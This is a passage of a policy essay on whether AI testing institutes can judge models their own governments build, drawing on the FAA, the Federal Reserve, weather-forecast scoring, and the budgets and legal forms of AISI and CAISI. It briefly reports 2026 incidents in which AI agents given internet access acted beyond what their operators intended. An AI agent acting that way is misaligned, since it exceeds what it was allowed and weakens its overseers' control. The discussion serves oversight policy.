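American law used to require the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too lenient with the fast-growing airline. Congress removed the promotional duty that October. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address the public impression of a conflict between the two duties, and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or work.

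Rewording the FAA's mandate did not make the agency independent of the companies it regulates. It continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, including Boeing's 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA also kept a double role unrelated to promoting aviation. It employs most of the country's air traffic controllers and is responsible for the safety of their work. Since 2005, a separate office in its safety branch has overseen the branch that runs air traffic control, but both branches answer to the same administrator.

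In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate or run any part of aviation, reviewed records of flights there from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had access to these data but had left the helicopter route open.

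Blaming the double role alone would be unfair, since a separate overseer might also have missed the pattern in so much data. But the case weakens the argument that a body that runs a system will use its inside knowledge to judge it better. The FAA had that knowledge, yet it was an outsider with access to the records who did the counting, and only after the collision.

### The Federal Reserve as operator and supervisor

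The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, runs many of the systems that move money between banks. Fedwire handles large transfers, another service handles batches of smaller ones such as wages, and FedNow, which opened in July 2023, handles instant payments. The Fed also supervises many of the banks that use these services. It supervises The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, because the company runs a payment network that competes with Fedwire. The Clearing House also runs an instant payment network that competes with FedNow. Aldine would be in a similar position to The Clearing House if it had to submit its model Larch to the builder of Rowan.

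Congress dealt with part of the problem in 1980 by regulating the Fed's prices. Over the long run, the fees for its payment services must cover their full cost, including the taxes a private company would have paid and the profit it would have needed. If a service costs $100 million a year to run, and a private owner would have needed another $15 million for taxes and profit, the Fed has to aim for $115 million in fees. It therefore cannot use its public status to undercut The Clearing House. Fed policy also separates the managers of these services from the staff who supervise banks, and holds Fedwire to standards at least as strict as those for comparable private systems.

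The weak point is that the Fed applies those standards to itself. The most useful safeguard is probably that its customers notice failures at once. On 24 February 2021 an operational error stopped Fedwire and several other services for some hours, and the Fed could not have hidden it from the thousands of banks trying to send money. An AI model that gives slightly dangerous advice to a few users fails less visibly.

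The Fed also both sets interest rates and supervises banks, a combination that attracts more argument. Carrigan's book describes a House of Representatives hearing on it in March 2010, after the financial crisis. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, defended the combination, arguing that what supervisors learn about banks helps the Fed set interest rates and decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that a central bank might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as their supervisor.

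Congress left both roles with the Fed but created a vice chair for supervision to give that work more weight. It also moved consumer protection to a new bureau that the Fed would fund but not control. Many people thought the Fed and other regulators had neglected consumer protection in favour of their main work.

### How a weather centre keeps its rivals' scores

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, produces global forecasts and since February 2025 has run an AI forecasting model alongside its older physics-based one. It also keeps the official scores for other centres' deterministic forecasts, which give a single prediction rather than a range. Those centres include national weather services that compete with ECMWF for the best results. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, gave it this job in 2011, according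 to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*.

ECMWF comes closer than almost any other public body to judging its own AI model alongside everyone else's. This is tolerable mainly because ECMWF decides very little. A WMO commission sets the method for calculating the scores. Under WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012), the forecasting centres produce their scores by this common method and exchange them through ECMWF, which collects and publishes them. If ECMWF misreported another centre's score, that centre would notice, because it had supplied the number.

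The rules have to be detailed because a centre could otherwise raise its scores a lot through small choices. One standard score, the anomaly correlation, measures how well a forecast predicts departures from normal weather. The scorer subtracts the normal value for each place and time of year from both the forecast and the actual weather, then correlates the two sets of differences. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

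The result depends on what counts as normal. Here is an invented forecast for four towns, in degrees Celsius:

| Town | Normal for the town | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern town A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Northern town B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Southern town A | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Southern town B | 20 | 19 | 19 |

The forecast departs from normal by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the actual weather by +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the correlation between them is 0. If a centre instead used a single normal of 10 degrees for the whole map, the forecast departures would be −9, −9, +9 and +9, and the actual ones −9, −11, +11 and +9. The correlation would rise to 0.995, because the centre would get credit for knowing that the south is warmer than the north.

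The revised rules of 2011 therefore require every centre to use the same normals (ECMWF presentation, 2011). They also require a common grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, rather than the earlier 2.5, and a set method for transferring forecasts to that grid without smoothing them further.

Smoothing can improve a forecast's score while making the forecast less useful. Suppose a forecast shows a storm of strength 10 in the wrong town. Measured by squared error, it loses 100 points for the storm that did not arrive and another 100 for the storm it missed. A forecast with no storm loses only 100. The 2011 rules added scores for "forecast activity", which measure how much a forecast varies, so that users can see when a centre has scored well by smoothing its forecasts. This check has become more important since then because AI models trained to minimise squared error tend to produce smooth forecasts.

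Centres also exchange lists of the weather-balloon stations they use for comparison, which makes it harder to leave out stations where their forecasts score badly. They also supply daily scores, which can be used to test whether a lead could be luck. If ECMWF beats a rival on average over 90 days, a statistician can draw 90 days at random from that period, allowing repeats, calculate the average lead, and do this thousands of times. If the middle 95% of those averages includes zero, the lead may well be due to chance.

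ECMWF has more power over the scores for ocean waves. Its *Working with the WMO* explains that the other centres send in their forecasts, and ECMWF calculates and publishes the results. This makes it easier to introduce new scores, and a single set of calculations is likely to be more consistent. But the other centres have to either trust ECMWF's calculations or keep their own forecasts and repeat the calculations themselves. Every centre can learn from the published scores, but ECMWF also sees the other centres' forecasts, and it acknowledges that the job lets it "immediately identify weaknesses in its wave forecasts compared to others".

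ECMWF keeps some advantages even under the stricter system. The common normals come from its own reconstruction of past weather, so it supplied part of the standard used for scoring. However, the normals are the same for everyone, and other centres can examine them. In 2012 a WMO expert group discussed Japanese research on how a change of normals affects the scores, and recommended opening the scoring website to all WMO members. Japan's weather service, not ECMWF, keeps the scores for forecasts that give a range of possibilities.

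### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Memorable cases are a poor basis for generalising, so Carrigan examined whether agencies with mixed duties perform worse in general. He used grades from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office applied to nearly every federal programme from 2002 to 2008. He took only the part of each grade that reflected whether the programme had achieved its goals, scored from 0 to 100. He then matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the scores for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight.

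He counted an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points below all the others taken together. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for an agency's budget and political leaning, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same government department. His standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 2 to 17 points, so the direction is much clearer than the size. (A review of the book from the Cato Institute puts the mixed agencies 32% below the pure regulators, but on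 these averages it is 24%.)

The mixed agencies seem to have done both jobs equally badly. In Carrigan's figures, their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, which does not support the obvious explanation that mixed agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other work.

He also tested whether staff in mixed agencies were confused about what they should achieve. In a government survey, 29.1% of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% in the other two groups. This confusion explained some of the performance gap, but mixed agencies still did worse after he controlled for it.

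Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always separate the roles. Even when two goals conflict, the tasks that serve them may depend on each other. Someone who decides where companies may drill needs to know what the safety inspectors know, and two agencies may share that knowledge badly, as the bureaus that preceded the MMS did. An agency can reduce the conflict by keeping its internal groups apart, but it then loses some of the coordination that justified combining them. He also argues that political and public preferences help determine which goals an agency favours, and a separate agency would answer to the same politicians.

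Carrigan's follow-up study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An AI institute that asks a company for early access to a model and then criticises that model has this problem even if it never builds models itself.

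These numbers call for caution. Officials of a Republican administration gave the grades, and conservative agencies got noticeably better ones. A difference in political leaning about as large as that between the Departments of Labor and the Interior went with a gap of 11 points. Only 11 agencies were pure regulators. Carrigan also could not compare agencies before and after a reorganisation, so agencies with inherently harder work may be the ones that end up with several duties.

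For Rowan, the study's most important limitation is that it covers mixed duties in general. An agency that gives grants to farmers and regulates pesticides would count as mixed, though it never has to judge its own product. We can therefore learn little from the data about whether testers go easy on their colleagues. One of Carrigan's side results may be more relevant. He checked whether other mixtures also went with low scores, and of the six kinds of programme he tried, he found a clear effect only for services that federal employees provide directly. Agencies that combined these services with other work scored 11 points lower. An institute that hosts a model as a service would be taking on this kind of work.

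### How well the cases fit AI

A fair test of whether holding both roles leads to failure would need more cases than the AEC, the MMS and NISA, because people study the MMS and NISA for their disasters. It would also count the double-role agencies that had no disaster and the single-role agencies that did. Single-role agencies also fail. Spencer Bachus, a member of the House, complained at the 2010 hearing that neither the New York Federal Reserve Bank nor the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the bank Lehman Brothers from disguising its debts. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not set interest rates, so a conflict with monetary policy cannot explain its failure.

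Carrigan points out that governments also reorganise after disasters partly because it is a visible way to respond. A government's decision to split an agency is therefore weak evidence that the agency's structure caused the disaster. Better results afterwards don't prove that the split worked either, because the government usually brings in new rules and more money at the same time, and managers are frightened. These doubts apply least to the AEC, because Congress split it after years of criticism rather than in response to a disaster.

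AI differs from all these fields, mostly in ways that make self-review harder. ECMWF can score its own forecasts because everybody can soon compare them with the actual weather. Nobody can look up how many dangerous abilities Larch has, so testers have to use their judgement, which gives a builder room to favour its own model.

A weather centre can also publish its whole test procedure without weakening the test, because forecasts are checked against weather that has not happened yet. If an AI institute published its test questions, builders could train their models on the answers. If it kept the questions secret, outsiders could not check them, and its own model builders might still find out what they were.

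The offshore safety bureau took until 2017 and 2018 to write procedures that investigators had asked for after a 2010 disaster. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so if a government waits for problems to appear before separating its testers from its builders, the reorganisation could last through several generations of models.

Some AI tests could still work much like the weather scores, and for those it would matter much less who did the scoring. An institute could ask Rowan and Larch to forecast future events, publish the scoring rules in advance and let both builders check the marking afterwards.

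## Choosing the legal form and the place in government

Most AI institutes rest on decisions that a minister could reverse as easily as the Department of the Interior merged its offshore bureaus again.

The legal form matters most when an institute has bad news to report. Suppose that a week before the launch of Rowan, the hypothetical public model, the government's AI institute finds that Rowan gives beginners useful help with making a toxin. Somebody will probably want to delay publishing the finding. Whether they can depends on who appoints the institute's head, who can change its mission, what powers it has and who decides what it publishes.

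### Six legal forms

| Form | Who appoints the head | Who can change the mission | Powers over companies | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a ministry (Britain's AISI) | The government | Ministers | None | The institute, as far as ministers allow |
| Centre inside a measurement institute (CAISSI in NIST) | The Department of Commerce | The secretary of commerce or the president | None | The centre and the department above it |
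| Regulator's office (EU AI Office) | The European Commission | EU legislators for its legal duties, the Commission for the rest | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines | The Commission, within secrecy rules |
| Unit hosted by a research institute or university (South Korea, Singapore) | The host, usually with the ministry that pays | The ministry and the host | None of its own | The host and the ministry, by agreement |
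| Hub across agencies (Japan, France) | The ministries that steer it | The same ministries | Only those its members already have | Each member for its own work |
| Laboratory run by a contractor (the proposed National AI Laboratory) | The contractor | The agency that pays, through the contract | None | Whoever the contract names |

A ministry can set up a unit like AISI in weeks, show it secret intelligence and give its findings directly to ministers. But no statute created AISI or CAISI, so ministers could rename them and narrow their work in 2025 without a vote.

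Belonging to NIST should give CAISI some extra protection. Laboratories across the country rely on NIST's measurements, and NIST's staff have a strong professional reason to refuse to change a result. But the secretary of commerce still rewrote the centre's mission in a press statement, and the president appoints NIST's director.

The European Union's AI Office is unusual in having legal powers. It is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy rather than a separate agency, and the Commission takes its formal decisions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The office can first ask a company for documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.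 The Commission can then require the company to fix the problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company, including for refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Aldine could therefore keep Larch away from AISI but not from the AI Office. These powers make the office less dependent on companies but not independent of the Commission, which wants European AI to succeed and pays for some of it. When the office launched, one director oversaw both its safety and enforcement units and its innovation and robotics units. The commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission had much the same problem. A panel of independent scientists is a useful safeguard because it can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, even if officials would rather leave it alone.

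South Korea put its institute inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, and Singapore gave the job to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. Hosts like these already have laboratories, a payroll and researchers who expect to publish, and a minister would probably find it harder to silence university researchers than civil servants. But a host can have its own interests. ETRI also builds AI models, so its testers and model builders share senior managers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis but leaves it inside ETRI.

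Japan's institute has its office in a public agency for information technology, and a committee of ministries steers it. In 2025 France set up INESIA, an institute that is not a separate legal entity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly. Four existing bodies do the work: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and a government team that analyses digital platforms.

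Hubs tend to be slow, because bodies that answer to different ministers have to agree on anything they publish together. But people may underrate their advantage for a double role. If Inria had built Rowan, LNE could judge it without the need for a new institution. This would help only if the hub's rules prevented Inria from editing the joint report.

### A laboratory run under contract

Since the Second World War, the United States has also used federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are laboratories that a government agency pays for and a university, non-profit organisation or company runs under contract. For example, NASA pays for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and sets its strategic goals, and the California Institute of Technology runs it. FAS wants the Department of Commerce to sponsor an FFRDC for AI, called the National AI Laboratory.

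The laboratory's staff, including its director, would work for the contractor. Federal hiring rules would therefore not apply to them, and a new secretary of commerce could not simply dismiss the director. This protection is limited, because a contractor that hopes to renew its contract will listen carefully to what the secretary wants.

Before creating an FFRDC, the department has to show that no existing source meets the need. This is harder to show because several FFRDCs already work on AI, though FAS says they have other missions. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University works for the Department of Defense, and the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which Commerce already sponsors, deals with security rather than the general evaluation of models.

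The department must also have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. FAS would give that oversight to an expanded CAISI. If the laboratory built Rowan, CAISI could judge the model from outside, which is better than self-review, but CAISI and the laboratory would answer to the same secretary. FAS also recommends that the two often exchange information, and even staff. That would probably make both better at testing, but some of the people judging Rowan would then have recently worked at the laboratory that built it, or be hoping to work there.

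Experts cited by FAS think the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should do and let the laboratory decide how to do it. This would suit an evaluator fairly well. Commerce could ask whether Larch helps people make biological weapons, and the laboratory would choose the tests. The contract would still have to allow the laboratory to publish the answer.

FAS also lists problems with FFRDCs. The Department of Energy tightened its supervision of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. Other critics have asked whether agencies seriously consider alternatives before renewing a contract, and whether laboratories drift into work outside their mission. Such drift is a danger for a public tester, because a laboratory could start with small research models and end up training a national one without anyone having decided that it should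 both test and build models.

An FFRDC also takes a long time to set up. For the cybersecurity one, the government gave notice in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later. FAS expects a new one to take about 18 months. Britain's AI minister told Parliament that AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). If that rate held, the tasks would be about twelve times as long (2 to the power of 18/5) by the time the laboratory opened 18 months later.

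### CAISSI since 2025

The American centre changed its name in June 2025 and again in September 2026, and neither change needed the consent of Congress. Between those dates, it changed leaders three times in about four months.

CAISI got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Burke, 2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Chris Fall, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset, and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. In early November,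 CAISI still had no permanent director.

At some point the centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress started asking why. The centre may be publishing less because it is small and has no permanent director, and some of its results may be secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a broader explanation. It links the centre's turn towards national security to a wider habit of treating AI models as security matters, for which governments relax the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight.

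Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect staff who still work there. The article does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work and that its findings could be toned down to please the technology industry. President Trump has asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. He also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" shortly after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Because the administration's policy relies on the companies' promises, it would be embarrassed if its own testers showed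 that a company had broken one.

Others think the new arrangement could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money, by putting it closer to the president. A finding that a model can help people make a biological weapon is of little use if nobody with authority reads it, and the centre is tiny and sits several levels down in a department with many other concerns.

Both could be right, since the same channel can be used to report findings to the White House and to receive instructions from it. So far there is little evidence of interference. Two anonymous sources describe a reporting arrangement, but neither the article nor anyone quoted in it identifies a finding that somebody changed. However, outsiders have no way to notice a change while the centre publishes nothing.

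The informality is itself a problem. If a law or a published order required the centre to brief the White House, Congress could ask what the briefings contained. When the request is informal, even the centre's staff may not know whether they are getting advice or an instruction. An acting head who also runs the whole of NIST would find it hard to establish which it is, or to refuse.

### What a statute would change

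In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also worked on the licensing proposals, wrote the bill. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI. The committee postponed resolving its disagreements about the budget and a cap on the number of technical experts.

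If Congress had passed such a law in 2024, a secretary could not have rewritten the centre's mission with a press statement. But the law would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026 unless it had also contained more specific clauses.

| Problem | Clause that would address it |
|---|---|
| A secretary changes the centre's name and mission | A name and a list of duties in the law |
| A director loses the job within days | A fixed term, with limited grounds for dismissal |
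| The director's post stays empty | A deadline for filling it, and a limit on how long an acting head may serve |
| The centre stops publishing | A duty to publish by a set date, with written reasons for anything it withholds |
| The White House gives informal instructions | A public record of contacts about particular models |
| Aldine refuses to hand over Larch | A legal duty on developers to give access |

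A law that gave the centre only a name, some duties and permission to spend money would solve just the problem in the top row. Even there, it might achieve less than intended. Rewording the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate, for example, changed little in how the agency certified aircraft.

The clause on dismissal is probably the hardest to make stick. American presidents have long disputed Congress's right to protect the heads of executive agencies from dismissal, and a president who wanted a director gone would have a good chance of succeeding. ​​​​

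A duty to publish looks more robust, because anyone can see when a deadline has passed without a report.

A statute can also make mistakes harder to correct. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap on experts from his own bill, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. If Congress passes the bill with a cap that proves too low, the centre will need another act of Congress to hire more experts.

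The licensing proposals from Obernolte and Lori Trahan would also give the centre more to do. Neither these proposals nor Maria Cantwell's Senate framework had become law by early December.

New duties would make independence from politicians more important. At present, somebody who pressures the centre can affect only the centre's own findings. If the centre also licensed private verifiers, the same pressure could affect every verifier that needed a licence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act reduces this risk a little by separating responsibility for licences from responsibility for test methods, though the secretary of commerce would still be in charge of both.

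### AISI in the Cabinet Office

AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science ministry it used to belong to. The change needed no vote in Parliament. In the same reorganisation, the Cabinet Office announced a new agency to run pensions, security vetting and the government car service "at arm's length". AISI is inside the department itself, alongside the staff who promote AI.

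The institute was already close to the prime minister. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office. The AI minister credited Leung with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. The same person therefore helped test the companies' models and carry out a policy that depends on AI investment.

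Being close to the centre of government does give AISI influence. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and published it. It warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The optimists about CAISSI hope for this kind of attention. But the warning also supported an international initiative that Burnham was launching that day, so this episode does not show what would happen to a finding that embarrassed the government.

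AISI's own accident is a better test. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and that it stopped all relevant activity once it detected the incident. AISI then investigated and published the results. It is now tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

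AISI deserves credit for publishing the results, but it was investigating itself, even though it had not built the model. Aviation has a separate body to investigate accidents, and AISI's legal form does not provide for such a body.

### What Parliament can ask of AISI

On 7 September, the day of Narayan's statement, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained that the committee could not get a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) writes that the committee asked in July, but its request "went unconfirmed until this week". AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a date in a week when Parliament was sitting.

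AISI appeared on 13 October, about three months after the request. It sat on a panel with senior officials, after former employees of AI companies and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the chair says the officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act on AI safety.

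The delay may have been only poor scheduling during a reorganisation. But the reorganisation also left a gap in oversight, because the House of Commons appoints this committee to examine the business department and its public bodies, and AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. The MPs who take the closest interest in AISI are therefore not formally responsible for scrutinising its department. A statute could require AISI to report to Parliament every year and could name the committee that should question it.

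The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but points out that it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. This cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anybody will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

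The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Three of them bear directly on AISI's legal form:

- No law gives public testers a right of access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies what companies claim about safety.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

MPs have worried for years about AISI's access to models. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that a committee was concerned that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite the companies' promises at Bletchley Park. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AISI had nevertheless tested more than 30 models by October 2025, all by voluntary arrangement.

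Parliament could close these gaps without turning AISI into a regulator, by giving it a right to examine models and giving another body the power to stop them. This would fit the committee's view that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. Separating the powers would also let AISI's scientists report an uncertain finding without automatically triggering a ban. However, companies may become less forthcoming under a legal duty. An engineer who now explains a model's odd behaviour to AISI as a favour might then hand over only what the law requires.

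Ministers have avoided saying whether AISI will get powers. When an MP asked in July 2025, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In a letter to Byrne in September 2026, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Burnham went a little further on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in Parliament. The prime minister set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and using AI for good (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He wanted independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check whether developers were managing risks well. He thus accepted the committee's point about verification in principle, but did not say whether the experts would come from AISI, who would pay them or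 whether a company could send them away. He offered the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not promise AISI a right of access.

The government may take a while to reply formally. It missed the two-month deadline for answering a September report by another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation in Britain.

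The committee's ten gaps all concern developers in general, and a public model like Rowan would raise a further problem. If the Cabinet Office ran Rowan for civil servants, AISI would easily get access because the model would belong to its own department, but AISI would need a right to publish its findings without that department's permission.

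## Paying for the institute and hiring its staff

Whatever its legal form, an AI institute can test only as many models as its money and staff allow. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A small budget can also make an institute less independent, because it has to borrow the computers and experts it cannot afford, often from the companies it tests.

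### The American and British budgets

Congress sets CAISSI's budget every year and provided up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The House bill that would establish the centre in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not name a figure.

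AISI knows its budget further ahead. It has £240 million for the four years from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). That averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same accounts report that AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff.

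In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spends this money over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year, about twelve times CAISSI's.

Even so, Britain is putting more money into AI companies than into testing their models. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI firms, has up to £500 million in government backing, and the October package added £60 million. The difference is unsurprising, because supporting an industry usually costs more than inspecting it. But if the unit bought shares in Aldine, the government's institute would be testing a model, Larch, from a company the government partly owned.

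### How many testers the money buys

An institute with an annual budget of $10 million could employ about 23 people if it spent 70% of the budget ($7 million) on staff and each person cost $300,000 a year, including pension and insurance. The other 30% would pay for computing, offices and outside contracts.

Stein and colleagues estimated how much work those people would face. If the risks of AI remain high, they expect four of the hardest kinds of test to take 10 to 100 people a month each, for every new model or major update. In these tests, the staff would:

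- have weapons experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge;
- try to draw out abilities and tendencies that ordinary use does not reveal;
- study how people behave when they use the model;
- study the model's effects on society.

Judging the results would take another 3 to 20 people a month. One model would therefore need between 43 and 420 months of work.

| Annual budget | Whose budget | Staff | Models a year at 43 months each | Models a year at 420 months each |
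|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISSI now | 23 | 6 | 0.7 |
| $20 million | House bill | 47 | 13 | 1.3 |
| $80 million | AISI before the October increase | 187 | 52 | 5 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 233 | 65 | 7 |

The table overstates how much testing an institute can do, because it assumes that all staff test models all year, with no time for management, recruitment or leave. Even on that assumption, a centre with CAISSI's budget would need about 18 months to test a single model at the higher estimate. AISI tested more than 30 models in about its first two years, so its tests were probably narrower than the full set or closer to the lower estimate.

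Stein and colleagues also made an estimate from other industries. They counted the public staff who carry out or oversee audits in each industry, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American advanced AI in 2024. For medical devices, about 6.5 staff for each billion dollars of revenue gives roughly 160 for AI. They turned these results into ranges:

| Industry used for comparison | Public staff needed for American AI |
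|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | fewer than 30 |

The overall estimate of hundreds of staff rests partly on these ranges. In the example, AISI's budget pays for about as many people as the medical-device comparison suggests. CAISSI's pays for about as many as the accounting comparison suggests, though most people would say advanced AI is less well understood than accounting.

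The nuclear figure is weak because it starts from about 40 real staff in a very small market and multiplies that number by at least 30. Stein and colleagues call all these numbers rough and accept that a bigger industry does not necessarily need more audits. The numbers are also more than two years old. The industry has grown since then, which would raise the estimates, but AI agents can now do some of the testers' work, which would lower them.

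The number of staff a budget can support also depends on the pay assumed. At $600,000 a person, CAISSI's budget would pay for only 12 people. The Software Engineering Institute, the defence-funded laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or $186,000 per person including all other costs. At that rate, $10 million would support 54 people, although probably few of them would have trained a frontier model.

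FAS compares the full version of its proposed National AI Laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute. It also describes a prototype that would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Both versions would evaluate existing models and might train small ones.

Training a large model from scratch costs far more. FAS estimates that an industry-scale model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If the public model Rowan cost $100 million, a 10% overrun would cost as much as running CAISSI for a year. A body that both built and tested models would be tempted to cover the overrun from its testing budget, unless that money was reserved for testers.

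An institute can avoid this expense by testing models that others have trained, but FAS says such testing still needs millions of dollars of computing a year. In the example, CAISSI would have $3 million left for computing, offices and everything else, so it could easily run short of computers before staff.

### Who pays, and what they can influence

| Source of money | Example | Who gains influence |
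|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | CAISSI | Legislators every year, and the department that requests the money |
| Multi-year settlement | AISI | The finance ministry every few years, and the parent department in between |
| Industry fees | Review of new medicines in the United States | The industry as a whole, or a single company if it can choose its tester |
| Levy pooled by a third party | Oversight of American auditors | Whoever sets the levy and runs the fund |
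| Foundation that takes gifts | CDC Foundation | Donors, mainly over which projects go ahead |

Annual funding lets legislators respond quickly when an institute performs badly, but it also lets them punish one that embarrasses them. It also makes hiring harder, because a manager with money for one year cannot safely promise a three-year job. The Federation of American Scientists' 2024 paper *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* reports that NIST had received less than it requested every year since 2022.

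AISI's four-year settlement is better for planning. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* listed the £240 million in June 2025, about nine months before the period began. AISI still depends on its parent department to pass the money on.

ABC News reports that by August 2026 OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre. OpenAI may want faster and more competent tests, or it may prefer one strong federal tester to a different one in each state. Congress would supply the money, so OpenAI would gain no direct control. But a director who has to ask Congress for money every year will welcome a large company's support, and may hesitate to publish a report that could end it.

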